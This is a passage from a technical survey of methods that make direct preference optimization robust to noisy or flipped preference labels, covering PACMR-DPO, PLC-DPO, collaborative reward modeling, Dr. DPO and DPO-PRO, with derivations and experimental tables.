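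ROPO fixes the shape of its weight function in advance. PACMR-DPO, the method in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, learns the shape with a small network. The network takes the implicit margin $m$ and the sum of the two implicit rewards as inputs, and outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that give the weight $\sigma(am+b)$.

Training has two levels. The language model learns from the weighted comparisons at the inner level, and the network adjusts the weights at the outer level to improve some measure of the resulting model. If that measure is the DPO loss on trusted labels, then ideal weights recover the clean reward gaps, by the theorem described earlier.

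PACMR-DPO does without trusted labels. It translates a prompt from English into Chinese and back, leaves both responses alone, and checks whether the model still prefers the same response. Only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident count. The weights then change in three steps:

1. The language model makes a trial update with the current weights.
2. The method finds the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make preferences more consistent between the original and paraphrased prompts.
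3. It raises the weight of each training comparison whose own update points that way and lowers the weight of those that point the opposite way.

For the last step, it shifts the parameters slightly in both directions and measures how each pair's loss differs between the two shifts. This takes much less computation than calculating a separate gradient for every pair.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. One that always prefers the longer answer passes the test perfectly, since paraphrasing the prompt doesn't change the length of either answer. The consistency loss also keeps falling as the margins grow, so it can't determine how large they should be. The recovery theorem doesn't apply to this version because it requires trusted labels at the outer level.

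The experiments used Llama-2-7B, randomly flipped labels and one pass through the data. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of standard DPO. In the table, a tie counts as half a win. Dr. DPO is a loss that reweights comparisons against a worst case.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 39.1% | 37.8% | 42.6% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 45.4% |
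| rDPO | 66.4% | 70.7% | 70.6% | 62.6% | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.2% | 75.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Fixed weight $\sigma(m)$ | 72.1% | 76.5% | 68.3% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 60.0% |
| Weight network, trusted labels | 70.7% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 61.4% |
| PACMR-DPO | 73.8% | 76.3% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 80.4% | 62.0% |

PACMR-DPO beat rDPO in all six settings, although the flips were uniform, which is the noise that rDPO assumes. It's less clear that learning the weights was necessary. The fixed weight $\sigma(m)$ did about as well as the learned weights in two settings and clearly worse in two others. The version that the theorem covers, which uses trusted labels instead of the paraphrase test, had a lower win rate in five of the six settings, though often by very little. The paper suggests that a small trusted set may not represent the full range of preferences.

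The results also depend on the confidence threshold. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% reduced the win rate from 73.8% to 67.1%. This drop is much larger than PACMR-DPO's lead over Dr. DPO.

The learnt weights were lower on average for flipped labels than for unflipped ones. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. For dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, which are too close to correct much, and PACMR-DPO was less than one point ahead of rDPO.

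### Selective mixing, capped losses and new labels

*CompassDPO* (2026), originally called wDPO, separates two problems with doubtful labels that ROPO's loss handles together. Such labels push the model in the wrong direction and too hard. After a warm-up, CompassDPO mixes losses on a limited number of comparisons whose updates conflict with the preference direction the model has begun to learn. It also softly caps the highest losses, so that a few extreme comparisons can't dominate a batch but hard examples still contribute.

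Mixing of this kind can weaken a label without reversing it. If a share $\lambda$ of the loss comes from the opposite label, as in cDPO, then at a margin of −3 the model still moves towards the recorded label unless $\lambda$ exceeds 0.95. With $\lambda=0.5$, the push towards the recorded label is about half as strong as it is without mixing. Four language models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, were more robust when trained with CompassDPO than with DPO and related methods, especially when some labels were deliberately flipped.

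*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) introduces GAPO, which weights each comparison by how fragile its margin is, on the idea that wrong labels can produce margins that are brittle in the direction of the current training batch. GAPO ranked test pairs more accurately than losses designed for noise, under both random and length-dependent label flips. The paper warns against treating the resulting ranking of comparisons as an estimate of data quality.

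*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces doubtful labels in image preference data instead of weighting them. One picture may have better detail while the other matches the prompt better, yet the dataset records only an overall winner. The paper's method, Semi-DPO, first trains an image generator on pairs that pass a consensus filter. It then discards the labels on the conflicting pairs, uses the trained model to supply new ones, and repeats the process. A new label can reverse the old one, which no positive weight can do for a pair with a single label. But any bias the model learnt from the pairs that passed the filter can carry over into the new labels.

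### Does reversing labels add anything?

*PLC-DPO* directly compares weighting with reversal by training Qwen2.5-1.5B for one pass on UltraFeedback, without added flips, and measuring win rates against DPO on four sets of prompts. A version that only reduced the weight of uncertain comparisons averaged 53.4%. The full method, which can also reverse labels or pull a pair towards a tie, averaged 59.0%. Removing the flip state lowered the average to 51.6%, and removing the tie state lowered it to 57.6%, so most of the gain depended on the flip state.

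The full method showed its clearest trend on those four sets. Across all seven sets in the main experiment, it averaged 54.2% and lost to DPO on two. One of the four sets had the largest difference between the full method and confidence weighting, 66.9% against 58.1%, but it contained only 80 prompts. Nobody knew which of the original labels were wrong, so the gain doesn't show that the method reversed the incorrect ones.

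Luo and colleagues repeated the training setup with randomly flipped labels so they could see where each method made its corrections. They trained for two passes with three random seeds and measured each model's win rate against DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Averaged over flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the win rate was 54.0% for PLC-DPO and 54.1% for their own RW-DPO. It was 45.3% for rDPO, 40.7% for DPO and 36.8% for cDPO, even though rDPO and cDPO used the true flip rate.

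RW-DPO can reverse labels in principle, but with the settings in this experiment its reliability weights stayed above one half, so it only weakened suspect labels. Its label-dependent weight, which it applies inside the likelihood as FA-DPO does, was still enough to match PLC-DPO.

With 20% of labels flipped, 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on flipped comparisons, the share expected if it had chosen comparisons at random. RW-DPO's share was 43%. Luo and colleagues calculated PLC-DPO's share from the final model, which may already have learnt some wrong labels, so its corrections could have been better aimed earlier in training. In the *PLC-DPO* paper's own test with 20% corruption, a corrupted comparison had a higher flip weight than an uncorrupted one about 73% of the time.

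PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%. Some of their advantage therefore comes from changes to training that help even without added errors, such as limiting the influence of surprising labels on close pairs.

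## Does low confidence mean a bad label or an uncertain model?

FA-DPO, RE-PO, PLC-DPO, RW-DPO and ROPO all weaken or reverse some labels whose implicit margin is low or negative. A wrong label can cause a low margin, but the margin can also be low because the two responses are about equally good, or because the label is right and the model has not yet learnt the difference.

### Three pairs with the same margin

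Suppose three comparisons each have a margin of −0.4, so the model gives each recorded label a 40% chance.

The first is the near tie from earlier, between two almost identical sets of egg-boiling instructions. Training should keep its margin near zero.

The second example is a real pair from a public dialogue dataset. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate unreliable labels. A user asks what "antisocial" means. The response labelled as better is a confused request for clarification, while the other explains the word clearly. Training should reverse this label, or at least ignore it.

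In the third case, the preferred response solves an algebra problem correctly, and the rejected one drops a minus sign in its last line. The label is right, but the model can't yet distinguish the two. Training should give the label full weight because the model can still learn from it.

A method that uses only the margin must treat all three pairs the same. DPO gives each a gradient weight of 0.60, and FA-DPO gives each 0.33 if their flip probabilities are all 0.2. FA-DPO can assign them different flip probabilities, but it estimates these from lengths, text probabilities and implicit rewards, none of which shows whether an algebra answer is correct.

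### Two kinds of uncertainty

Annotator noise is randomness in the labels, which remains however good the model becomes. Model uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned about a comparison, and more or better data can reduce it. Much of the literature calls these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. The egg instructions are a case of annotator noise, since another annotator might well choose differently, while the algebra problem is a case of model uncertainty.

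*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives each reward an interval instead of a single value. Suppose a model scores both responses at 2, so the margin is zero and the preference probability is 50%. If each score is accurate to within 0.1, the probability lies between 45% and 55%, and the pair is a near tie. If each score could be off by 1.5, the probability could be anywhere between 5% and 95%, and the model has learnt almost nothing about the pair.

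In principle, the margin and the interval together could distinguish all three causes. A narrow interval around zero suggests a tie, a narrow interval well below zero suggests a wrong label, and a wide interval suggests a comparison that the model hasn't learnt. *RewardUQ* lists the reward margin as a separate measure, which captures uncertainty about the preference without modelling uncertainty about the reward. The correction methods for DPO mostly use only the margin.

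### Where a margin comes from

Every DPO margin starts at zero, where it carries no information about any label. The first update shows what it measures afterwards. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of pair $i$'s margin with respect to the model's parameters. After one small step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, the margin is approximately

$$m_i\;\propto\;\sum_j g_i\cdot g_j$$

The term with $j=i$ is always positive, so a pair's own label raises its margin, whether or not the label is right. Other comparisons raise the margin if their labels point the same way and lower it if they point the opposite way. A negative margin therefore means that similar comparisons lowered the margin by enough to outweigh the $j=i$ term. The label may be wrong, or the pair may be an exception to a pattern that most of the data follows.

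A pair's margin is more informative when the model computing it has not learnt from that pair's label. Khorasani and colleagues achieve this with auxiliary models. Training for a single pass has much the same effect, because the model computes each margin before learning from that pair's label. Neither approach helps if the labels on other pairs are misleading.

### How early mistakes protect themselves

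A correction method weakens the labels that contradict the model, but when the model has learnt something false, those are the labels that could fix the error. Suppose that in a large group of similar comparisons, 80% of labels favour the better response and the other 20% are flipped. Early in training, the model gives the worse response a reward 2 higher than the better one, perhaps because the first batches favoured long answers. The table shows the average push on the reward gap, with positive numbers meaning a push towards the better response.

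| Treatment of labels that the model contradicts | Average push |
|---|---|
| Keep them at full weight (DPO) | 0.68 |
| Weaken them (FA-DPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$) | 0.17 |
| Drop them | −0.02 |
| Reverse them | −0.12 |

Giving the correct labels less weight slows the model's recovery but doesn't prevent it. If the model is wrong by 4 instead of 2, the FA-DPO push falls to 0.04, compared with 0.78 for DPO, so the worst mistakes take longest to correct. Dropping the correct labels leaves only the flipped ones, which make the mistake slightly worse. Reversing the correct labels makes four fifths of the evidence point the wrong way. PLC-DPO limits its correction to 85% of the loss, and in this example the remaining 15% of ordinary DPO almost cancels the reversal, so the model would barely move.

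A model that selects its own training data keeps the labels that fit its current errors, and training on those labels reinforces the errors. Zhang, Jing and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

### Warm-up and detached weights

A warm-up delays correction until the margins contain some information. In *PLC-DPO*, the first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without either the warm-up or the confidence gate lowered its average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%. Removing the flip state caused a smaller drop.

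The length of the warm-up seems to matter less. With a 7-billion-parameter model and no added flips, the win rate was 57.9% without a warm-up, 58.3% when the warm-up took the default 7% of training, 64.4% at 15% and 59.1% at 30%. These results show no clear trend, and differences of a few points could come from the random seed. When 20% of labels were flipped, lengthening the warm-up from 7% to 30% raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6% but barely changed how well the method detected flips.

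PLC-DPO detaches the weights by treating them as constants in the gradient, but this works only within a single update. The next batch's weights still come from the updated model, including anything it has wrongly learnt, so the feedback loop across updates remains. *PLC-DPO* has no ablation without detachment, so how much detachment helps is unknown.

### Two models that filter data for each other

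Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), the method in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the 70% or 80% of comparisons on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. If the two models have made different mistakes, a correct label that contradicts one model can still be used to train it, because the other model selects its training data. CRM also sorts the data from large margins to small at the start of each pass, which keeps the two models at a similar level. The exchange of low-loss examples comes from Co-teaching, a 2018 method for image classification.

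Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on HH-RLHF, a set of human-labelled dialogues, and measured how often the models ranked pairs correctly on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

| Training | 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.53% | 65.78% | 64.42% |
| One model filters its own data | 71.24% | 70.39% | 67.56% |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.72% | 72.62% | 71.50% |
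| Two models filter for each other, no ordering | 75.06% | 74.11% | 72.25% |
| Full CRM | 77.63% | 76.19% | 74.36% |

With 40% of labels flipped, a model that filtered its own data scored 6.8 points below full CRM and 4.7 points below CRM without ordering. This is good evidence that self-filtering is a disadvantage, although it still beat no treatment. Having two models is not enough by itself. With no added flips, an ensemble of two independently trained reward models scored 68.79%, while the two CRM models individually scored 76.42% and 77.63%.

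It is less clear that CRM works by removing wrong labels. Its lead over the ordinary reward model on this benchmark shrank from 11.1 points to 9.9 as the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%. Averaged over three training sets and both kinds of test data, the lead was 4.3 points with no added flips, 6.4 with 20% and 5.4 with 40%. With 40% flipped, 83% of the highest-loss comparisons under CRM had flipped labels, but so did 78% under an ordinary reward model.

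All the added flips were random, which suits the method. Both models learn from the same dataset, so if annotators consistently reward long answers, both models will probably learn that preference, and neither will reject the labels that caused it.

### What PLC-DPO's diagnostics measure

The 73% given earlier for PLC-DPO's flip weights is an AUROC, a statistic on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. *PLC-DPO* reports 0.731 with 20% of labels flipped at random. The average flip weight was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the rest. Because unflipped pairs were four times as common, they still received about 62% of the total flip weight.

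Results were much worse in a second test, which used what *PLC-DPO* calls hard-pair corruption. At a 20% flip rate, the AUROC was 0.493, no better than guessing. At 5% it was 0.293, so the method usually rated untouched labels as more suspect than corrupted ones. The AUROC rose above 0.5 only at a 30% flip rate. The 0.731 therefore doesn't show how well the method detects flips in general.

On 8,000 unaltered pairs that PLC-DPO had not trained on, the flip weights also predicted where a separate reward model disagreed with the dataset's labels, with an AUROC of 0.779. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and nobody checked which side was right. Two models can agree because both detect a wrong label, or because both are biased towards longer answers. The comparison is also not independent of the paper's win-rate tests, most of which used the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2,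 as the judge. A method that corrects labels towards this model's rankings should win more often when that model is the judge.

For ties, there is some human evidence from MultiPref, whose pairs PLC-DPO scored without further training.

| Annotators' judgments | Pairs | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The weights are in the right order, and with so many pairs the differences are statistically significant. But the differences are tiny. Unanimous pairs differ from divided pairs by 0.009, and from pairs that most annotators called ties by 0.019. Even in the last group, nine tenths of the weight goes to the clean and flip states. A developer couldn't use these weights to pick out individual ties.

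The method also partly mistakes ties for flips. In another test, *PLC-DPO* mixed in pairs whose two responses had equal scores. The average tie weight was only 0.010 higher on those pairs than on ordinary ones, while the flip weight was 0.067 higher. This confusion didn't hurt the results. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the share of such pairs in the training data rose from 0% to 30%. When neither response is better, reversing the label does little harm and may cancel some of the original label's arbitrary effect.

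### Votes from several reward models

A single reward model gives one reward gap per pair, but an ensemble also shows how much that gap varies between models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For every pair, they computed the average reward gap, which they call preference strength, and its standard deviation across the ten models. The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

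On separate validation data, GPT-4's choices matched the original labels for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. GPT-4 is an old model and its choices are not ground truth, but such a steep drop in agreement is hard to explain unless many of the labels on the lowest-strength pairs are wrong. Reversing the labels on the fifth of the training pairs with the lowest preference strength also improved reward models trained on those pairs.

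The standard deviation across models should indicate model uncertainty. In one pair, the responses were almost identical questions about a user's running plans. The average gap was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.22, so the models consistently gave the two responses similar scores. In a pair that Wang and colleagues consider mislabelled, the average gap was −5.86 and the standard deviation 0.75, so the models consistently scored the response labelled as worse higher than the other.

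Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they all learnt from the same labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for instance, the members of an ensemble train on the same data and differ only in their random seeds. If the labels are consistently biased, every member will learn that bias, and the standard deviation across members will be low. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward, but don't eliminate it.

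### Correct labels that are too hard

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) give a reason to drop hard pairs even if their labels are correct. They split the data in half, trained DPO models on each half and measured the loss on the other, repeating this three times. They defined a pair's difficulty as its average loss. The same pairs tended to be hard regardless of the training data and random seed, and across four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

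Gao and colleagues then trained on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, which they call Selective DPO. The win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Correcting labels with a separate reward model raised the win rates only to 13.1% and 15.9%. They conclude that many hard pairs have correct labels but exceed the model's capacity. They support this with results on another dataset, where a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on 64% of the pairs and a 14-billion-parameter model did best with 81%. If the hard pairs were simply mislabelled, the larger model should not benefit from training on more of them.

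In another test, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs and found no improvement, which they take as a sign that label noise isn't the main cause. But if half of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would still leave half wrong, so the test only rules out that most of them were wrong. Reversal may have worked for Wang and colleagues because they reversed only the weakest fifth of a noisier dataset, and most of the labels in that fifth seem to have been wrong.

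Dropping hard pairs can hurt a model if their labels are correct. After training with Selective DPO, which drops these pairs, Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30.4% after DPO. Part of the gap came from correct answers that were marked wrong because of their format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

Other work reaches different conclusions about hard pairs, partly because it defines them differently. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) treats the pairs with the smallest implicit margins as the most valuable because they have the largest gradients. A flipped label also has a large gradient, so this argument assumes the labels are right. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) finds that pairs with small score gaps make worse training data for plain DPO, but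 argues for handling them differently instead of discarding them. A small score gap suggests a near tie, whereas a high loss on unseen data can come from any of the three causes.

### Telling the causes apart

Developers can distinguish the causes of low confidence by collecting evidence from sources other than the model being trained. The table shows the expected results of three tests for a pair whose margin is slightly negative.

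| Test | Near tie | Flipped label | Correct label, not yet learnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask several new annotators | Votes split | Most reject the label | Most confirm the label |
| Train on more comparisons of the same kind | Margin stays near zero | Margin falls further | Margin becomes positive |
| Score the pair with a stronger model | Gap near zero | Gap favours the other response | Gap favours the labelled winner |

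The most direct way to tell a bad label from an uncertain model is to have more people label the same pair. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, notes that examples near a model's decision boundary can be both the most informative and the most often mislabelled, which is a reason to collect repeated labels there. A handful of labels can still mislead, because ten new annotators judging an exact tie will split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. Repeated labels also can't expose an error that most annotators share. To limit the cost, a developer can relabel a random sample. Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest 5% of the dataset, though only to estimate its overall noise rate.

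*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures annotator noise and model uncertainty separately, using repeated annotations for the first and disagreement within an ensemble for the second. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests its uncertainty estimate by reversing training labels and by scoring unfamiliar kinds of data. If the estimate rises in both tests, a high value on a new pair could mean either a bad label or an uncertain model.

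For the second test, the developer should leave the pair itself out of training, because training on its label would raise its margin. Most of the extra comparisons also need correct labels. If annotators make the same mistake throughout a category, more data will make the model more confident in that mistake.

Gao and colleagues' experiment with different model sizes comes closest to the third test, although it measured the benefit of whole groups of pairs rather than the ranking of individual pairs. A stronger model is most useful where answers can be checked, as in algebra, because on matters of taste its choice is just another opinion. The stronger model should also have learned from different labels, because a larger model trained on the same dataset can reproduce the same errors.

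## What do distributionally robust losses protect against?

In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the developer specifies a set of distributions close to the training data and chooses the model that does best under the worst of them. DRO does not try to identify which labels are wrong. Several variants of DPO use it, often to address label noise, but optimising for the worst case can give wrong labels more influence.

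### What the set allows to vary

Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss, as before. The robust objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(m)]$$

where $\mathcal U$ is the ambiguity set, the collection of distributions that the developer wants to guard against. One can picture an imagined adversary who looks at the current model and picks the distribution $Q$ in the set that makes its loss largest.

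The protection a distributionally robust loss gives depends on what the adversary can change. In a dataset where half the comparisons are about code and half are about poetry, an adversary that controls the weights of whole pairs could make any comparison count for more or less, without changing its label. If the adversary controls only the preference probability within each pair, every comparison counts the same, but a pair on which 70% of people prefer the first response could be treated as 60% or 80%. If it controls only the mix of prompts or groups, the data could shift from half code to mostly code, while the labels within each subject stay the same.

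*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also states, more generally, that the choice of set, as well as its size, defines the shift that the model is protected against. *TPO* (2026) combines changes in groups, prompts and preferences in one objective. However, a method's stated aim and its formula don't always match. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) aims its robust DPO at shifts in the prompts but defines the set over whole labelled comparisons, so the adversary can upweight a wrong label as easily as a rare prompt. Hong and colleagues' adaptive preference scaling, described earlier, gives each pair its own set.

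### Why a worst case favours wrong labels

An adversary who controls pair weights puts them on the comparisons with the highest losses, and flipped labels are often among these.

Suppose one label in five is flipped, and the developer measures the size of the set by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Removing every flipped comparison changes the data by a divergence of $\log(1/0.8)=0.223$, so a set of that size is just large enough to include the clean data. But it also includes a dataset in which half the comparisons are flipped, because raising the flipped share from a fifth to half changes the data by exactly the same amount. If the flipped labels have higher losses, the adversary will choose this dataset over the clean one.

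Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace this to a difference in timing. DRO guards against data changing after training, so it is pessimistic about the data the model will meet. Robust statistics deals with contamination that happened before training. It takes an optimistic approach, trying to undo the damage by minimising the loss over both the model and the possible clean datasets. According to *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024), the pessimistic version gives more weight to large losses, while the optimistic version gives them less. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that many classical estimators for data with outliers are optimistic in this sense.

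A flipped label is contamination before training, so the optimistic version is the natural one for label noise.

### Dr. DPO uses the best case

Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustifying DPO, comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. For $n$ comparisons with implicit margins $m_i$, its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}\Big)$$

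where $\beta'>0$ sets the strength of the reweighting and is separate from DPO's $\beta$. Differentiating with respect to one margin gives DPO's gradient weight, $\sigma(-m_i)$, multiplied by

$$w_i=\frac{\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\sum_j\sigma(m_j)^{1/\beta'}}$$

This share rises with $\sigma(m_i)$, the probability the model gives the label. Dr. DPO therefore lowers the weight of high-loss pairs, and a smaller $\beta'$ lowers it further. As $\beta'$ grows, the weights become equal and the method turns into DPO.

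Wu and colleagues' objective selects the distribution with the highest average log-likelihood, and therefore the lowest loss, although they call this a worst case. In their example, one pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and another, with a flipped label, has −1.0. At $\beta'=0.1$, nearly all the weight goes to the first pair.

The table applies the formula to four pairs, one of them flipped. The last column shows the real worst case for a KL set, where each weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta'$ and is smaller for larger sets.

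| Pair | Model's probability for the label | DPO | Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta'=0.5$ | Worst case, $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and easy | 0.9 | 25% | 47% | 64% | 7% |
| B, correct but close | 0.6 | 25% | 32% | 28% | 10% |
| C, correct but not yet learnt | 0.3 | 25% | 16% | 7% | 21% |
| D, flipped | 0.1 | 25% | 5% | 1% | 62% |

Multiplying by $\sigma(-m)$ gives each pair's share of the total gradient weight. The flipped label's share is 43% under DPO, 14% under Dr. DPO with $\beta'=1$, and 3% with $\beta'=0.5$. Under the worst case, it is 74%. But Dr. DPO also reduces the share of pair C, whose label is right, from 33% under DPO to 21% with $\beta'=0.5$.

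### What Dr. DPO does to the reward gaps

At the default setting, $\beta'=1$, the Dr. DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the average $\sigma(m)$. Over a full dataset, the same model minimizes this loss and the average of $\sigma(-m)$, which is the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues use. In practice, training takes the logarithm batch by batch, which rescales each batch's update. The shared optimum may explain why Dr. DPO and the fixed weight $\sigma(m)$ had win rates within 0.6 points of each other in the PACMR-DPO experiments on summaries.

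So Dr. DPO with $\beta'=1$ inherits the sigmoid loss's tolerance of flips, including uneven ones under the conditions given earlier, and it also fails to recover the size of the gap. For $\beta'$ above 1 the fitted gap is finite. With many labels on one pair, it is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is DPO's gap times a constant. At $\beta'=2$ the constant is 2. In the example of careful and careless annotators, Dr. DPO fits gaps of 2.42 and 0.73, so their ratio is 3.3, the same as under DPO, when it should be 1. Dr. DPO can reduce the harm that flips do to a limited model, but in a flexible one it does nothing to even out noise that differs between groups.

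Wu and colleagues also claim to prove an upper bound on the loss under an ideal dataset with correct rankings. Their proof mistakenly uses the log-likelihood in place of the loss, which has the opposite sign. With the sign corrected, the Dr. DPO loss is a lower bound on the ideal loss, up to a constant, so reducing it does not guarantee that the ideal loss will fall.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, flipping labels at random. With no added flips, Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 63.6% for DPO and 64.4% for rDPO. With 40% of labels flipped, the figures were 58.8%, 55.2% and 57.1%. Dr. DPO's lead over DPO grew from 2.6 points to 3.6, so most of the lead was present without added noise. They attribute that initial lead to errors already in the dataset, but this test can't confirm it.

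The win rates, for which GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, are harder to interpret. When 40% of the labels were flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, as expected, but Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Random flips shouldn't improve a model, so at least part of Dr. DPO's resulting 12.7-point lead probably comes from variation between runs.

### DPO-PRO and the preference within a pair

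Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that the preferences are the noisy part of the data, while prompts and responses are usually reliable because the developer controls how they are collected. Their method, DPO-PRO (DPO with preference robustness), keeps the weight of every pair fixed and lets only the preference probability vary.

It starts from a soft label, an estimate of $q$ for each pair instead of a single choice. The adversary may replace $q$ with any probability $p'$ such that

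$$\frac{(p'-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho$$

This is a limit on the chi-squared divergence, and $\rho$ sets the size of the set. For a fixed model the loss is linear in $p'$, so the worst case is always at one end of the allowed range. If the model favours the first response, the adversary lowers the probability to $q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. If it favours the second, the adversary raises the probability by the same amount. Since $\ell(-z)-\ell(z)=z$, the robust loss for one pair is

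$$q\,\ell(\hat\Delta)+(1-q)\,\ell(-\hat\Delta)+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|\hat\Delta|$$

with the last coefficient capped where $p'$ would leave the range from 0 to 1. The first two terms are the DPO loss with a soft label. The third penalises a large reward gap in either direction, and its coefficient is largest when people are evenly split. There is no inner optimisation to run, so the extra computation is negligible.

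Setting the derivative to zero shows which pairs change. The table uses $\rho=0.1$.

| Soft label $q$ | Penalty coefficient | Fitted probability, DPO-PRO | Fitted gap, DPO | Fitted gap, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.155 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.145 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.81 | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 0.96 | 4.60 | 3.14 |

DPO-PRO assigns a gap of exactly zero to any pair with $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65. It moves the fitted probability most at the edge of that band, where it turns a 65% preference into a tie.

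Kim and colleagues say this prevents overconfidence when the preference signal is weak. But the Bradley–Terry model already fits a small gap to a pair with divided labels, so the penalty partly adjusts for near-tie randomness a second time. If label flips caused the division, the penalty also moves the estimate in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with a clean probability of 0.90, the soft label is 0.74 and DPO-PRO fits 0.60, which is further from 0.90 than cDPO's 0.64.

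DPO-PRO needs soft labels, which limits its use in practice. A developer can get them by averaging several annotators' votes, querying an AI judge repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores into probabilities. With one hard label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty's coefficient is zero, and DPO-PRO is plain DPO. The penalty therefore vanishes on the data where DPO overshoots most. A soft label between 0 and 1 already gives each pair a finite target without the penalty.

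Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing hard labels, for instance to 0.9 and 0.1. With $\rho=0.1$, the adversary then moves 0.9 to 0.805 if the model ranks the pair as the label does, and to 0.995 if it ranks the pair the other way. In the second case the pair gets almost the full DPO gradient, much as in a worst case over pair weights, although here the adversary can't make the gradient larger than DPO's.

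*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to rankings of several responses. It keeps the list of candidates fixed and lets an adversary change only the ranking, moving at most a share $\rho$ of the probability (a limit on total variation). Near ties and inconsistent annotators are among its motivations. With two responses, the loss reduces to cDPO with flip rate $\rho$ when the model agrees with the label, and to plain DPO when it disagrees. Unlike DPO-PRO's penalty, this loss still has an effect on hard labels.

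### DPO-PRO's results at each noise level

Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback. They took the "true" preference probabilities from a reward model, Eurus-7B, and mixed each one with its reverse at a rate $\alpha$, as in the flip equation with uniform noise. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, judged first by reward-model score and then by GPT-4o-mini.

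| Method | Reward model, $\alpha=0$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judge, $\alpha=0$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
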